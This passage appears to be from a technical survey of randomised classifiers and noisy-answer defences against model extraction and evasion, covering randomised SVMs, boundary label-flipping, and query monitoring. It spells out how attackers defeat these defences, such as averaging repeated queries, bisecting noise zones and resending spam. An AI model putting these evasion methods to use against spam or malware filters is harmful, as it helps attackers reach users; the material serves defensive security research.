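$$f + (1-f)\big(p\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-p)\,\varepsilon_2\big)$$

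Randomising leaves the first term unchanged and increases the second, so the defender should use the better classifier alone. If $f$ is 10%, a classifier with a 5% error rate has a total error rate of 14.5%, and mixing it evenly with one that has a 7% error rate raises the total to 15.4%.

The one exception is when randomising leads the attacker to target the less vulnerable classifier. Suppose attacks on $h_1$ affect 10% of inputs, attacks on $h_2$ affect 20%, and the attacker always targets the classifier that best fits the defender's answers. A defender who uses only $h_2$ has an error rate of 24%. If the defender mixes the two evenly and the attacker breaks the tie by choosing $h_1$, as the model assumes, the error rate falls to 15.4%. An attacker who cared about the damage would choose $h_2$ anyway, and then the defender should never mix. Vorobeychik and Li expect attacks on either classifier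 to affect about the same share of inputs in most real cases.

They also studied attackers who can tell which inputs the defender currently classifies correctly. This makes randomising more attractive, but using only the better classifier is still usually best. They advise designers to decide which kind of attack they face. Spam tends to be indiscriminate, while spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, is closer to their model of a targeted attack.

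### Alternating between sets of features

The assumption that an attack hurts both classifiers equally may be too pessimistic. Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, had tried random alternation on a spam filter whose two classifiers used different features. They combined more than 250,000 word features into 20 with little loss of accuracy. A naive Bayes filter using anywhere from 5 to 100,000 features was about 97% accurate on the training emails. A defender can therefore give each classifier only some of the features and still have two good filters.

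Colbaugh and colleagues drew two random sets of ten features, which could overlap, and trained a linear classifier on each. They compared alternating randomly between these two with using a single classifier that had all 20 features. The data were 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails. Their simulated attacker knew the classifiers and added the same vector to the features of every message. The vector was chosen to maximize errors minus a penalty for its size. They calculated a separate attack for each defence.

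| | All 20 features | Random alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 66.1% | 86.8% |

Alternating between the classifiers more than doubled the error rate on ordinary mail, from 1.6% to 3.8%, but cut the rate under attack from 33.9% to 13.2%. At these rates, it lowers the overall error rate if the filter is under attack more than about 10% of the time. Randomising helped even though the attacker altered every message in the same way, which is closer to an indiscriminate attack than a targeted one. This is probably because one shift can't be the best attack on two classifiers with different features.

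Colbaugh and colleagues call the test preliminary. They didn't attack one of the ten-feature classifiers on its own, so the smaller feature sets may account for some of the improvement. They also gave the attacker the classifiers' weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether alternating between them makes the weights harder to find.

### A game in which both sides choose at random

A defender can also draw the weights of an SVM from a continuous distribution instead of choosing from a short list of classifiers. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which the attacker's changes are random too. The defender chooses the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution for each weight, and the attacker does the same for each feature of each altered training example.

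The defender's cost is the usual SVM objective, averaged over both sides' random draws:

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\big(\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2\big) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b))\big]$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ contain the means and standard deviations of the weights, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for long weight vectors. The attacker's loss increases when it moves examples away from their original positions and when the defender classifies examples correctly. Training searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can lower its expected loss by changing only its own strategy. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the means and standard deviations stay within fixed limits.

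The experiments tested linear SVMs on handwritten digits, a public collection of 75,419 emails, and about 12,000 PDF files, roughly half of them malicious. Each detector blocked 1% of legitimate inputs. The attacker knew the classifier perfectly and could make changes up to a set limit. The comparison included an ordinary SVM, a non-random version of the same game, and an SVM trained to withstand the worst possible changes to a limited number of features.

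On spam, only the randomised game and the worst-case method were more robust than the ordinary SVM. The same two did best on PDFs, though they detected slightly less malware when there was no attack. On digits, the randomised game did about as well as the non-random game in one task and the worst-case method in the other. (Again, the detection rates appear only as graphs.)

Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to the two successful methods spreading the weights more evenly over the words, so that an attacker has to change more words to lower the score by the same amount. They leave open how this relates to the use of random strategies.

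Their cost functions suggest that the defender's randomness contributed little to the improvement. The SVM objective is convex, so its average over random weights is never lower than its value at the mean weights, and the $\|\sigma\|^2$ term adds to the cost. The defender therefore does best against any attacker by randomising as little as the rules permit, and the same argument applies to the attacker. In the experiments, the smallest permitted variance was $10^{-6}$ for the weights (a standard deviation of 0.001) and $10^{-3}$ for the altered examples. Training on noisy examples penalises large weights, which may be why the weights became more even. The test attacker also knew the classifier, so hiding its weights can't explain the improvement.

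### Searching when the answers vary

Nelson and colleagues had left open whether randomising makes it harder to find an accepted input by querying. *Near-optimal Evasion of Randomized Convex-inducing Classifiers in Adversarial Environments* (Madani and Vlajic, 2019) examines this question for filters that each block a convex region. Randomising makes bisection unreliable, so the attacker chooses an acceptable risk of being blocked and looks for the input closest to the one they wanted to send that stays within that risk.

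*Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence* (Madani, 2021) describes the method in detail. The attacker changes one feature at a time, as in the corner search, and repeats each query to estimate the probability that the filter blocks that input. Gaussian process regression fits a smooth curve to these estimates and calculates the curve's uncertainty at each point. The attacker then queries the most uncertain point, updates the curve, and continues until no point is very uncertain.

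Madani tried this on two toy examples. In one, the filter has a single feature and blocks any value below a threshold, which it picks at random from 3, 4 and 5. The attacker starts at 0 and wants an input that always passes, so the best answer is 5. The ordinary search took 34 queries and stopped 0.62 short on average, where the filter still blocks some attempts. The new method took 122 queries and was off by 0.002. In the other example, the filter blocks everything inside a circle whose radius is 5, 6 or 7. The ordinary search took 57 queries and stopped 1.58 short, while the new method took 254 and went 0.55 too far.

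Madani concludes that randomising multiplies the number of queries only by a constant, so evasion still takes a polynomial number of queries. The evidence for the size of that constant is thin. It comes from two examples, one with a single feature and one with two, and depends on how smooth the attacker assumes the curve to be. The method also requires that the inputs with any chance of being blocked form a convex region. Circles with the same centre satisfy this, but two linear filters with different weights generally don't.

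An attacker can use a simpler method against two such linear filters, repeating each query and counting an input as blocked only if every attempt fails. The inputs that both filters block form a convex region, so the corner search finds an input that needs only small changes and that at least one filter accepts. If the defender chooses between the filters with equal probability, this input gets through at least half the time, and a spammer can send it twice. The earlier search with 1,000 features took at most 20,000 queries. Repeating each query up to 25 times raises the limit to 500,000, and the chance that the search ever mistakes an input that one filter accepts for one that both block is less than 0.1%. An attacker who gets only one attempt needs an input that both filters accept, which may require larger changes.

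*PopSkipJump* (2021) reports a similar result for several recent randomised defences built around a deterministic model. It adapts HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only labels, to classifiers whose answers vary. The new attack did as well against the randomised versions as HopSkipJump did against the underlying models, so the defences added no robustness to attacks of this kind. As the answers become less random, the number of queries the new attack needs approaches the number HopSkipJump needs.

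## The randomised support vector machine of 2014

In *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) proposed drawing the weights of a linear SVM from a continuous distribution, so that there is no short list of classifiers for an attacker to recover. If the defender only alternated between two classifiers, the attacker would have just those two to copy.

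The defender replaces the weight vector $w$ with a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix describes how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. The defender trains for the widest distribution from which a single draw still classifies reliably. *Gaussian Margin Machines* had already described a learner that uses a Gaussian distribution over weights, but to improve accuracy. On handwritten digits, that learner did better than SVMs on average, and its test error varied less between training samples.

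Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wanted to mislead people who probe the classifier. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) explains the appeal. A detector that uses all the information in its training data can be hard to fool at first, but an attacker who keeps probing can learn from its answers how much each feature matters. Random answers are meant to prevent the attacker from learning this.

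### How much the weights may vary

Treat the constant $b$ as one more weight, on a feature that always equals 1, so that the score is just $w \cdot x$. When $w$ is Gaussian, the score is Gaussian too, with mean $\mu \cdot x$ and variance $x^\top \Sigma x$. A draw classifies $x$ correctly if the score has the same sign as the true label $y$, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{y\,\mu \cdot x}{\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}}\right)$$

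where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. If the defender wants this probability to be at least $1-\delta$, the distribution has to satisfy

$$y\,\mu \cdot x \;\geq\; \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\,\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}$$

Let $\mu = (1, 1)$ and take a malicious training example at $x = (2, 1)$, which has a mean score of 3. For 95% reliability, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, so the standard deviation of the score can be at most $3/1.645$, or about 1.82. If the two weights vary independently and have the same standard deviation, it can be as high as 0.82, which is large compared with their mean of 1. At that level, the first weight would be negative in 11% of draws, but the classifier would still classify this example correctly 95% of the time.

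An ordinary SVM requires $y\,w \cdot x \geq 1$ for every example that doesn't violate the margin. The randomised SVM replaces the 1 with a multiple of the score's standard deviation, so that the margin leaves room for the weights to vary.

### The training problem

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues find the distribution with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation in which one of the unknowns is a matrix such as $\Sigma$. The version below is a reconstruction that combines the reliability constraint with the objective of a closely related program in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015). The 2014 program may have a different objective.

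$$\max_{\mu,\,\Sigma}\ \log\det\Sigma \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\mu \cdot x_i \geq \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\,\sqrt{x_i^\top \Sigma x_i}\ \text{ for all } i, \quad \|\mu\| \leq 1$$

The determinant of $\Sigma$ measures the volume of the region that the weights typically fall in. Without the limit on $\mu$, the defender could keep doubling the mean and all the standard deviations without violating a constraint. The problem isn't convex as written, but it becomes convex if the unknown is $S = \Sigma^{1/2}$, since $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}$ is then $\|Sx\|$. If the two classes overlap, no distribution satisfies every constraint, and the defender has to allow violations and penalise them, as in an ordinary SVM.

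Adding a second training example close to the boundary sharply limits how much the weights can vary under the program. With $\mu$ still at $(1, 1)$, a malicious example at $(1, -0.8)$ has a mean score of only 0.2, and the standard deviation of its score can be at most 0.12. If both weights vary independently and equally, the standard deviation of each has to fall from 0.82 to 0.095.

The program finds a much wider distribution, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.71 for the two weights and a correlation of 0.98 between them. Because the weights rise and fall together, their effects on the second example nearly cancel. But most of the extra variation scales both weights in proportion, which is useless because it doesn't change the labels. The weights vary six or seven times as much as in the narrow distribution, but the median draw turns the boundary by about 4°, compared with under 3°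 for the narrow one.

A worse problem with the wide distribution is that in about 6% of draws, the weights point more than 90° away from $\mu$, and the classifier gets most inputs wrong. The constraint permits this because it limits how often each example is misclassified, but not how many are misclassified in the same draw. If the weights must vary independently but can vary by different amounts, their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.11, and these reversed draws almost never occur.

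A designer would probably want independent weights anyway, to keep the problem small. The Hotmail filters had 290,000 features, so a full covariance matrix for them would have about 42 billion distinct entries. In the 2015 program, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could restrict $S$ to a diagonal matrix, which has one entry per feature. The solver then took 2 seconds with 100 features and 1,000 constraints, and 35 seconds with 200 features and 5,000 constraints.

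### The case against a fixed classifier

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that using a fixed classifier against an adversary is generally Pareto suboptimal, meaning the defender could improve either accuracy or variance without worsening the other. A fixed classifier has no variance. If the training examples lie some distance from its boundary, the defender can vary the weights a little at random, and almost every draw will still label all the examples correctly.

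This is convincing when the two classes have a gap between them. When they overlap, randomising usually costs some accuracy, but often surprisingly little. Suppose the mean classifier has the best possible boundary, and random draws shift that boundary back and forth with a standard deviation of $s$. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs per unit of distance near the boundary, and let the probability that an input is malicious rise from one half at the boundary at a rate of $a$ per unit of distance. For small $s$,

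$$\text{disagreement with the mean classifier} \approx 0.8\,\rho s, \qquad \text{increase in the error rate} \approx a\,\rho s^2$$

With $\rho = a = 1$ and $s = 0.05$, a draw disagrees with the mean classifier on 4% of inputs, but the error rate rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, because most of the disagreements are on inputs where the mean classifier is barely better than chance. Doubling $s$ doubles the disagreement to 8% but quadruples the increase in error to one percentage point, so the trade-off becomes less favourable as the defender randomises more. The advantage disappears if the classes meet at a sharp boundary, because every disagreement is then an error.

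The claim about accuracy is therefore plausible, but it is less clear that variance is the right thing to maximise. The two-example case shows that a distribution can have a large variance in the weights and hardly any in the labels, and an attacker sees only the labels. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, complain that the proposals for randomised classifiers gave no formal argument that randomisation is needed and no way to choose the best distribution. Maximising the variance selects one distribution, but it does not account for what the attacker gains from a successful attack or how they would respond to the defence.

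### How random answers disrupt a precise search

The same three researchers wrote the attack in the 2015 paper, which makes it easier to see what the defence is good at. The attack targets a fixed linear classifier that returns only labels. The attacker tracks the set of weight vectors consistent with all the answers so far, and approximates it by the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. Finding the ellipsoid means solving the program above, with queries in place of training examples and 1 in place of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$. Both the defender and the attacker are working out how far the weights can vary without contradicting the data they have, which is the training data for the defender and the classifier's answers for the attacker.

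For the next query, any input at right angles to the centre of the ellipsoid will cut it in half, whatever the classifier's answer. But poorly chosen cuts can leave it very thin and still very long, so the attacker picks the input that cuts across its longest axis. For a classifier with 25 features and a target error of $10^{-4}$, this method took less than 3% of the queries needed by uncertainty sampling, an older method that queries the inputs whose labels are least certain under the current model.

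Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume here that the target is deterministic and free of noise. Against a randomised SVM, drawn afresh for every query, the attack soon goes wrong. As the centre of the ellipsoid approaches $\mu$, the queries approach the mean boundary, where each answer is close to random. A wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains $\mu$, and no later step recovers it. Eventually the answers contradict one another, and no ellipsoid fits them.

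*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* confirmed that the 2014 defence is more robust than simpler ones to existing attacks that construct their own queries. Flipping every answer with the same small probability, for example, did not work well. Such randomness, which doesn't depend on the input, raised the cost of extracting most linear classifiers from about $0.09 to $3.65 in Amazon queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, that is an increase from 900 queries to 36,500.

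### The experiments and the objections to them

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their SVM on synthetic and real data. They found that randomising increased the distance between the weights an attacker recovered and the mean weights. On some data sets, the share of evasion attacks that succeeded also fell from 80% to 65%.

Miller and colleagues are not persuaded by the defence. Their main objection is that the attacker still gets mostly correct labels, because the defence is designed so that any single draw is reliable. An attacker who trains a surrogate on those labels should get a decent classifier, as the defender does from imperfectly labelled training data.

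Miller and colleagues also point out that a large distance from the mean weights doesn't show that the copy is poor. Suppose two words always appear together in real emails, so that $x_1 = x_2$. A copy with weights $(2, 0)$ then labels every real email exactly as a classifier with weights $(1, 1)$ does, although the two weight vectors point 45° apart. With thousands of correlated word features, a copy's weights can differ from the classifier's in many ways without changing how it labels real emails. A better test would have been fidelity, which measures how often the copy and the classifier give the same label.

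The accuracy of the draws limits how low the fidelity can be. If every draw is wrong 5% of the time, an attacker who recovered a single draw would have a copy that agrees with the service at least 90% of the time, by Vorobeychik and Li's bound of twice the error rate. The mean classifier is an even better copy on inputs that satisfy the reliability constraint. It labels all of them correctly, so it disagrees with the service only when the draw is wrong, at most 5% of the time. The defender can make the copy worse only by making the service less accurate.

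This bound covers ordinary inputs and doesn't directly limit how well the defence protects against specially constructed ones, so the evasion results are the most relevant evidence. They show a modest drop in the attacker's success rate, from 80% to 65%, which could vanish if the attacker can resend. With a fresh draw for each attempt, sending every message twice gives a success rate between 65% and 88%. It is 65% if the same messages always get through, and 88% if every message has a 65% chance on each attempt. A spammer who sends everything twice might then do better against the randomised SVM than one who sends everything once does against the fixed SVM.

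### Recovering the mean by averaging

An attacker can also attack the randomness itself. Suppose the service makes a fresh draw for each query and the attacker sends the same input $x$ many times. The share of positive answers approaches

$$p(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu \cdot x}{\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}}\right)$$

This equals one half exactly when $\mu \cdot x = 0$, whatever $\Sigma$ is. The boundary of the mean classifier is therefore the set of inputs that the service accepts half the time. The attacker can look for it with the methods that work on a fixed classifier, using an estimate of $p(x)$ in place of each label. The estimates also give the attacker a score, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, measured in standard deviations, which labels from a fixed classifier don't reveal.

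Near the boundary, repeating a query $n$ times gives this score with an error of about $1.25/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation takes around 160 queries, a hundredth takes 16,000, and a thousandth takes 1.6 million. Each further decimal place therefore takes 100 times as many queries, whereas bisection against a fixed classifier needs only three or four more.

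Storing past answers and returning the same one for a repeated query wouldn't stop this, because the attacker can change the input slightly each time and average the answers.

The attacker doesn't need to repeat queries at all, in fact. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* reports that the defence is "not secure against traditional passive learning algorithms", meaning methods that learn from a batch of labelled inputs without choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. A very simple method of this kind shows why. The attacker sends random inputs $x_i$ whose features are independent standard Gaussian variables, multiplies each input by its answer $y_i$ (either $+1$ or $-1$), and takes the average. For a fixed classifier,

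$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x\,] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

so the average points in the direction of the weights. With fresh draws, the right side becomes the average direction over all draws. If the weights vary equally in every direction, this is exactly the direction of $\mu$. The only effect of the randomness is to make the average shorter, which makes the sampling noise relatively larger. Even if the draws typically point about 25° away from $\mu$, this attacker needs only about 23% more queries than against a fixed classifier. (If $\Sigma$ is stretched in some directions, the average can be off target, and the attacker would do better to fit the formula for $p(x)$ to the answers.)

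For 25 features, averaging needs roughly 4,000 queries to get within 0.1 of the right direction, 400,000 to get within 0.01, and 4 billion to get within 0.0001. A careful search against a fixed classifier needs on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, or a few hundred to get within 0.0001. Better methods could reduce the number of queries averaging needs, particularly if the weights vary little and the attacker concentrates on the uncertain region. But they can't be as fast as bisection, because each answer near the boundary gives so little information.

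The defence seems to make precise extraction much harder, often with little loss of accuracy, but it hardly affects how difficult it is to make a rough copy. How useful that is depends on what the attacker wants, and evasion tends to need only a rough copy. Suppose the attacker wants to get $(2, 1)$ accepted by an SVM with mean weights $(1, 1)$, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Lowering the first feature by 3 reaches the mean boundary, where the input gets through half the time. Lowering it by 3.63, about a fifth more, gets it through 95% of the time, so an attacker who can make the larger change doesn't need to know exactly where the boundary is.

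### When to draw new weights

All of this assumes that the defender makes a fresh draw for each query. The defender could instead draw once per user, per day or per week, and this choice matters about as much as the choice of distribution.

Fresh draws disrupt bisection, but customers will notice the inconsistent results. If a sender mails 20 people a legitimate message that only just meets the 95% requirement, and the filter makes an independent draw for each copy, there is a 64% chance that at least one copy is blocked. The sender will wonder why other colleagues received it. Fresh draws also let a blocked attacker try again and hope for a better draw.

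If each user gets a permanent draw, the answers are consistent and resending a query reveals nothing new. But each user then faces a fixed classifier, and every attack on fixed classifiers works again. An attacker with a dummy account can recover that account's weights as precisely as they like. Other users are protected because their weights are different. To have a 95% chance of evading another user's classifier, an attacker who knew $\mu$ would have to overshoot the mean boundary by about 1.6 standard deviations of the score. An attacker who knows only one account's weights has to overshoot that account's boundary by about 2.3, because both sets of weights vary. With 25 accounts, the attacker can scale the recovered weight vectors to the same length and average them, which reduces the required overshoot to about 1.7. Opening 25 accounts is not much of an obstacle, given that the campaigns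 Anthropic complained about in 2026 involved more than 20,000.

If the weights are redrawn once per period, an attacker has to extract them before the next draw. A line search of about 2,050 queries, the average in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, takes three weeks if the service allows 100 queries a day, and new weights every Monday would interrupt it twice. The defence then depends on the rate limit at least as much as on the randomness, and an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit. The attacker can also use last week's weights as a good first guess at this week's, and answers collected over many weeks average out to the mean classifier, just as they do when the weights are redrawn for each query.

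The reversed draws from the two-example case make the last two options riskier than they look. If 6% of draws get most inputs wrong, a fresh draw for each query gives a 6% chance of a bad answer each time, which is tolerable for some services. With a draw per user, 6% of users get a mail filter that hardly works. With a draw per week, every user has such a filter for about three weeks a year. A sensible defender would test each draw on held-out data and reject the bad ones. The weights would then no longer be strictly Gaussian, but that should matter much less than a week with a filter that hardly works.

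### Kernels and neural networks

The same construction works for a kernel SVM if the support vectors stay fixed and the defender draws their coefficients at random. The score is a sum of the kernel values $k(x_i, x)$ weighted by these coefficients, so it is still Gaussian, and the reliability constraint has the same form with the list of kernel values in place of $x$.

Random coefficients should be very effective against the attack of Ali and colleagues, which relies on locating boundary points to within $10^{-6}$. If the random draws move the boundary by 0.01, averaging the answers to that precision would take about 160 million queries per point, and the attack needs thousands of points. Random coefficients would do much less to hinder training a surrogate on the labels, for the same reason as in the linear case.

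Rota Bulò and colleagues also extend their randomised game to kernel SVMs. They suggest that, because both players act at random, the resulting classifier may cope better with attacks the designer did not anticipate.

Zhang, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, returned to the idea with two other colleagues in *Randomizing SVM Against Adversarial Attacks Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2018). They learn a distribution of classifiers meant to withstand manipulated inputs, including when the defender is uncertain about the attack. They report better resistance than robust SVMs with a single set of weights, at high accuracy, especially when the classes can't be separated cleanly. Their goal is to resist evasion, so these results don't answer Miller and colleagues' objection about how good a copy the attacker can train.

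Miller and colleagues also doubt that the method carries over to deep neural networks. The derivation depends on the score being linear in the random weights. In a deep network, a random change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the score is no longer Gaussian and the simple constraint no longer guarantees anything. A designer could randomise only the final layer, whose scores are linear in its weights, but the hidden layers would then stay fixed. The bends that Carlini and colleagues use to recover the hidden layers' weights would therefore occur at the same inputs in every draw, although an attacker would have to detect them through noisy answers.

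## Noisy answers and query monitoring as defences

A company that wants to use a randomised SVM has to train a new model. If it already has a classifier that works well, it may prefer to leave the classifier unchanged and add noise to some of its answers, or monitor queries and cut off customers who seem to be copying the model.

### Flipping labels near the boundary

Attackers who see only labels tend to send many queries close to the decision boundary, while most ordinary inputs lie far from it. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds noise only near the boundary. The owner chooses a distance $\Delta$, and inputs closer to the boundary than $\Delta$ fall in the sensitive zone. The service flips the label of an input in this zone with a fixed probability $q$, and returns the true label for all other inputs. This is a version of randomised response, a survey technique in which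 people privately toss a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully, so that no single answer exposes the person who gave it.

A neural network has no simple formula for the distance to its boundary, so the defence moves each feature up and down by $\Delta$, one at a time, and checks whether the label changes. This takes two extra evaluations per feature, or 226 for a model with 113 features. It would take about 580,000 per email for one of the Hotmail filters, although the owner of a linear classifier can calculate the distance directly.

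The flip probability comes from a guarantee that Zheng and colleagues call boundary differential privacy. Take two inputs in the zone with true labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the answers the attacker receives. These answers should reveal almost nothing about whether the true labels are the same:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \leq \frac{\Pr[y_1 = y_2 \mid a_1, a_2]}{\Pr[y_1 \neq y_2 \mid a_1, a_2]} \leq e^{\varepsilon}$$

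A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee. Suppose the two answers agree, and the attacker had no idea beforehand whether the labels were the same. The labels are the same if the service flipped both answers or neither, and different if it flipped exactly one, so the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-q)^2 + q^2}{2q(1-q)}$$

Setting this equal to $e^\varepsilon$ and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac12 - \frac12\sqrt{\frac{e^\varepsilon - 1}{e^\varepsilon + 1}}$$

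In the main experiments $\varepsilon$ was 0.01, which makes $q$ about 46.5%. Two matching answers then raise the probability that the true labels match from 50% to only 50.25%. With $\varepsilon = 0.64$, the weakest setting in the experiments, $q$ is 22%.

The service also has to store its answers and return the same one if the same input arrives again. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the true label comes up 53.5% of the time, so an attacker who got a fresh answer each time could identify it with 95% confidence from about 540 repetitions. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites an attack that defeats this defence if the answers aren't stored.

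Zheng and colleagues say that when answers are stored, an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries the attacker sends. But their definition limits only what the attacker can infer from two answers, and evidence from many answers adds up. The attacker can get fresh noise by changing the input very slightly each time, which also works against the randomised SVM.

The attacker may not need to learn any true labels in the zone. Twenty nearly identical inputs outside the zone all get the same answer, while inside it the chance of this is about four in a million. The attacker can use this test to find both edges of the zone by bisection, and for a linear classifier the boundary is exactly halfway between them. If each edge takes 20 steps, finding a point on the boundary takes about 800 queries instead of 20. This forty-fold increase may deter some attackers, but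 it doesn't guarantee protection.

### What the noise did in tests

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on two public data sets, one of poisonous and edible mushrooms and one of census incomes. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. The attacker knew the model's type and settings and sent up to 20,000 queries using line searches. With features scaled between $-1$ and $1$ and $\Delta = 1/8$, the noise reduced the copy's fidelity on inputs in the zone by up to 12%, but had little effect during the first 5,000 queries. The width of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise. Widening it from $1/64$ to $1/8$ lowered fidelity by up to 12%, while reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4%.

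The service still returned the true label for over 80% of queries in three of the four cases. If a service flips 46.5% of answers in the zone and 20% overall, about 43% of its queries fell in the zone. Most of these were probably the attacker's own, so ordinary customers should see fewer wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues also tried flipping labels everywhere, at a rate that gave the copy the same overall fidelity. Concentrating the noise near the boundary lowered the copy's fidelity there by 5% to 7% more.

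These gains are modest, and the attack didn't use any of the tricks above. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) objects that the copy's fidelity could still approach 90% with many queries, and that Zheng and colleagues don't discuss how to set $\varepsilon$.

In a spam filter, noise near the boundary could do harm. If a spam message is only just on the blocked side, the filter now accepts it 46.5% of the time. A spammer who tries five slightly different versions has a 96% chance of getting at least one accepted, and since the filter stores its answers, that version will keep getting through. The defence makes more sense for a company worried about copying than for one worried about evasion.

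Adding noise to scores while leaving the top label unchanged avoids these errors but offers almost no protection against attacks that use only labels. As *D-ADD* (2025) points out, the attacker can keep the most probable class and discard the rest.

Eidem and Jacobson (2018) proposed a simpler defence in *Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers*. When a customer's queries look risky, the service answers a small share of them with a label that is nearly right, such as the second-best guess, or with a vaguer one, such as "cat" for a picture of a tiger. Signs of risk include an unusually large number of queries, which the service counts over the customer's whole history so that splitting them into small batches doesn't hide the total. Vetted customers always get the unaltered label.

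Eidem and Jacobson report no experiments. Their service improves on the stored answers of Zheng and colleagues by also withholding the true label from near-duplicates of an altered query, which makes it harder to average out the noise by making tiny changes to the query. However, a two-class filter has no nearly right labels, and a small share of wrong answers is unlikely to damage a surrogate much.

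### Learning from noisy labels

In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues worked out more generally when an attacker can overcome noise. They treat extraction as active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Normally a person or an experiment supplies the labels. If the target classifier supplies them, any active learning method that generates its own examples is also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries.

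This lets attackers borrow from a large body of research. For SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, for example, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generate random points on their own computer and query only the one about which their current copy is least certain. On four data sets, this took 5 to more than 200 times fewer queries than the adaptive retraining of Tramèr and colleagues. The comparison slightly favours the newer method, because its copies were 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate on three of the data sets.

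Researchers in active learning have also studied labellers who make mistakes. Suppose a service gives the wrong label with a probability of at most $\rho$ on every input, where $\rho$ is below one half, and draws fresh noise for every query. The attacker can take an attack designed for exact answers, repeat each query and use the majority answer. If the original attack needs $Q$ queries and fails with probability $\delta$, the new one fails with probability at most $2\delta$ and needs

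$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; Q \,\ln\frac{Q}{\delta}$$

queries. The $(1-2\rho)^2$ is there because the closer the noise is to a coin toss, the more repetitions a reliable majority needs.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries to extract a linear classifier from a service that gave exact answers. If the service flips 40% of its answers and $\delta$ is 5%, the number rises to 1.8 million, at a cost of about $176. They kept the cost to $3.65 by using a method designed for noisy labels, which splits the problem into many smaller ones. Noise at this level would drive away the service's customers without making the attack expensive.

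The argument breaks down if the service stores its answers, or if it is wrong at least half the time on some inputs, because the majority answer can then be wrong too. A defender therefore does better to vary the noise with the input. If the defender gets a share $\nu$ of answers wrong and can choose which ones, an attacker who wants a copy with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ more than the original may need on the order of

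$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

queries in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 64 features and 5% wrong answers, that is about 1,600 queries for an extra error of 1% and 160,000 for 0.1%. As with random weights, only precise copies become expensive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still consider input-dependent noise the most promising direction for defences, but they suspect that a service would have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

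### Queries that look out of place

A defender who doesn't want to give wrong answers can look for suspicious queries instead. If an attacker chooses every pixel of an image at random, the result looks like television static. *When Not to Classify* (2017) points out that such queries are extreme outliers for every class, so a service should easily notice a series of them. Spreading the queries across many accounts doesn't hide them, because each one still looks like static.

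Attackers who start from real images and alter them, as Papernot and colleagues did, are harder to spot. In a follow-up also called *When Not to Classify*, Miller and Kesidis (2018) adapted their anomaly detector for evasion attacks to detect reverse engineering. The detector learns what ordinary inputs look like, so it needs no examples of attacks. It relies on the attacker having to query parts of the feature space that ordinary customers rarely query.

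Miller and colleagues report a test of the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The attacker started with 280 real photographs and retrained the surrogate six times, sending new queries at each stage. The detector examined these queries in batches. For the last two stages, the area under the ROC curve rose above 0.97 as the batches got larger. This area is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack batch a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

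The detector caught the attack before the surrogate was accurate enough for strong evasion attacks. But the surrogate was still fairly inaccurate at the end of the experiment, and few of the evasion attacks built on it succeeded, so the result shows only that the detector was faster than this particular weak attack.

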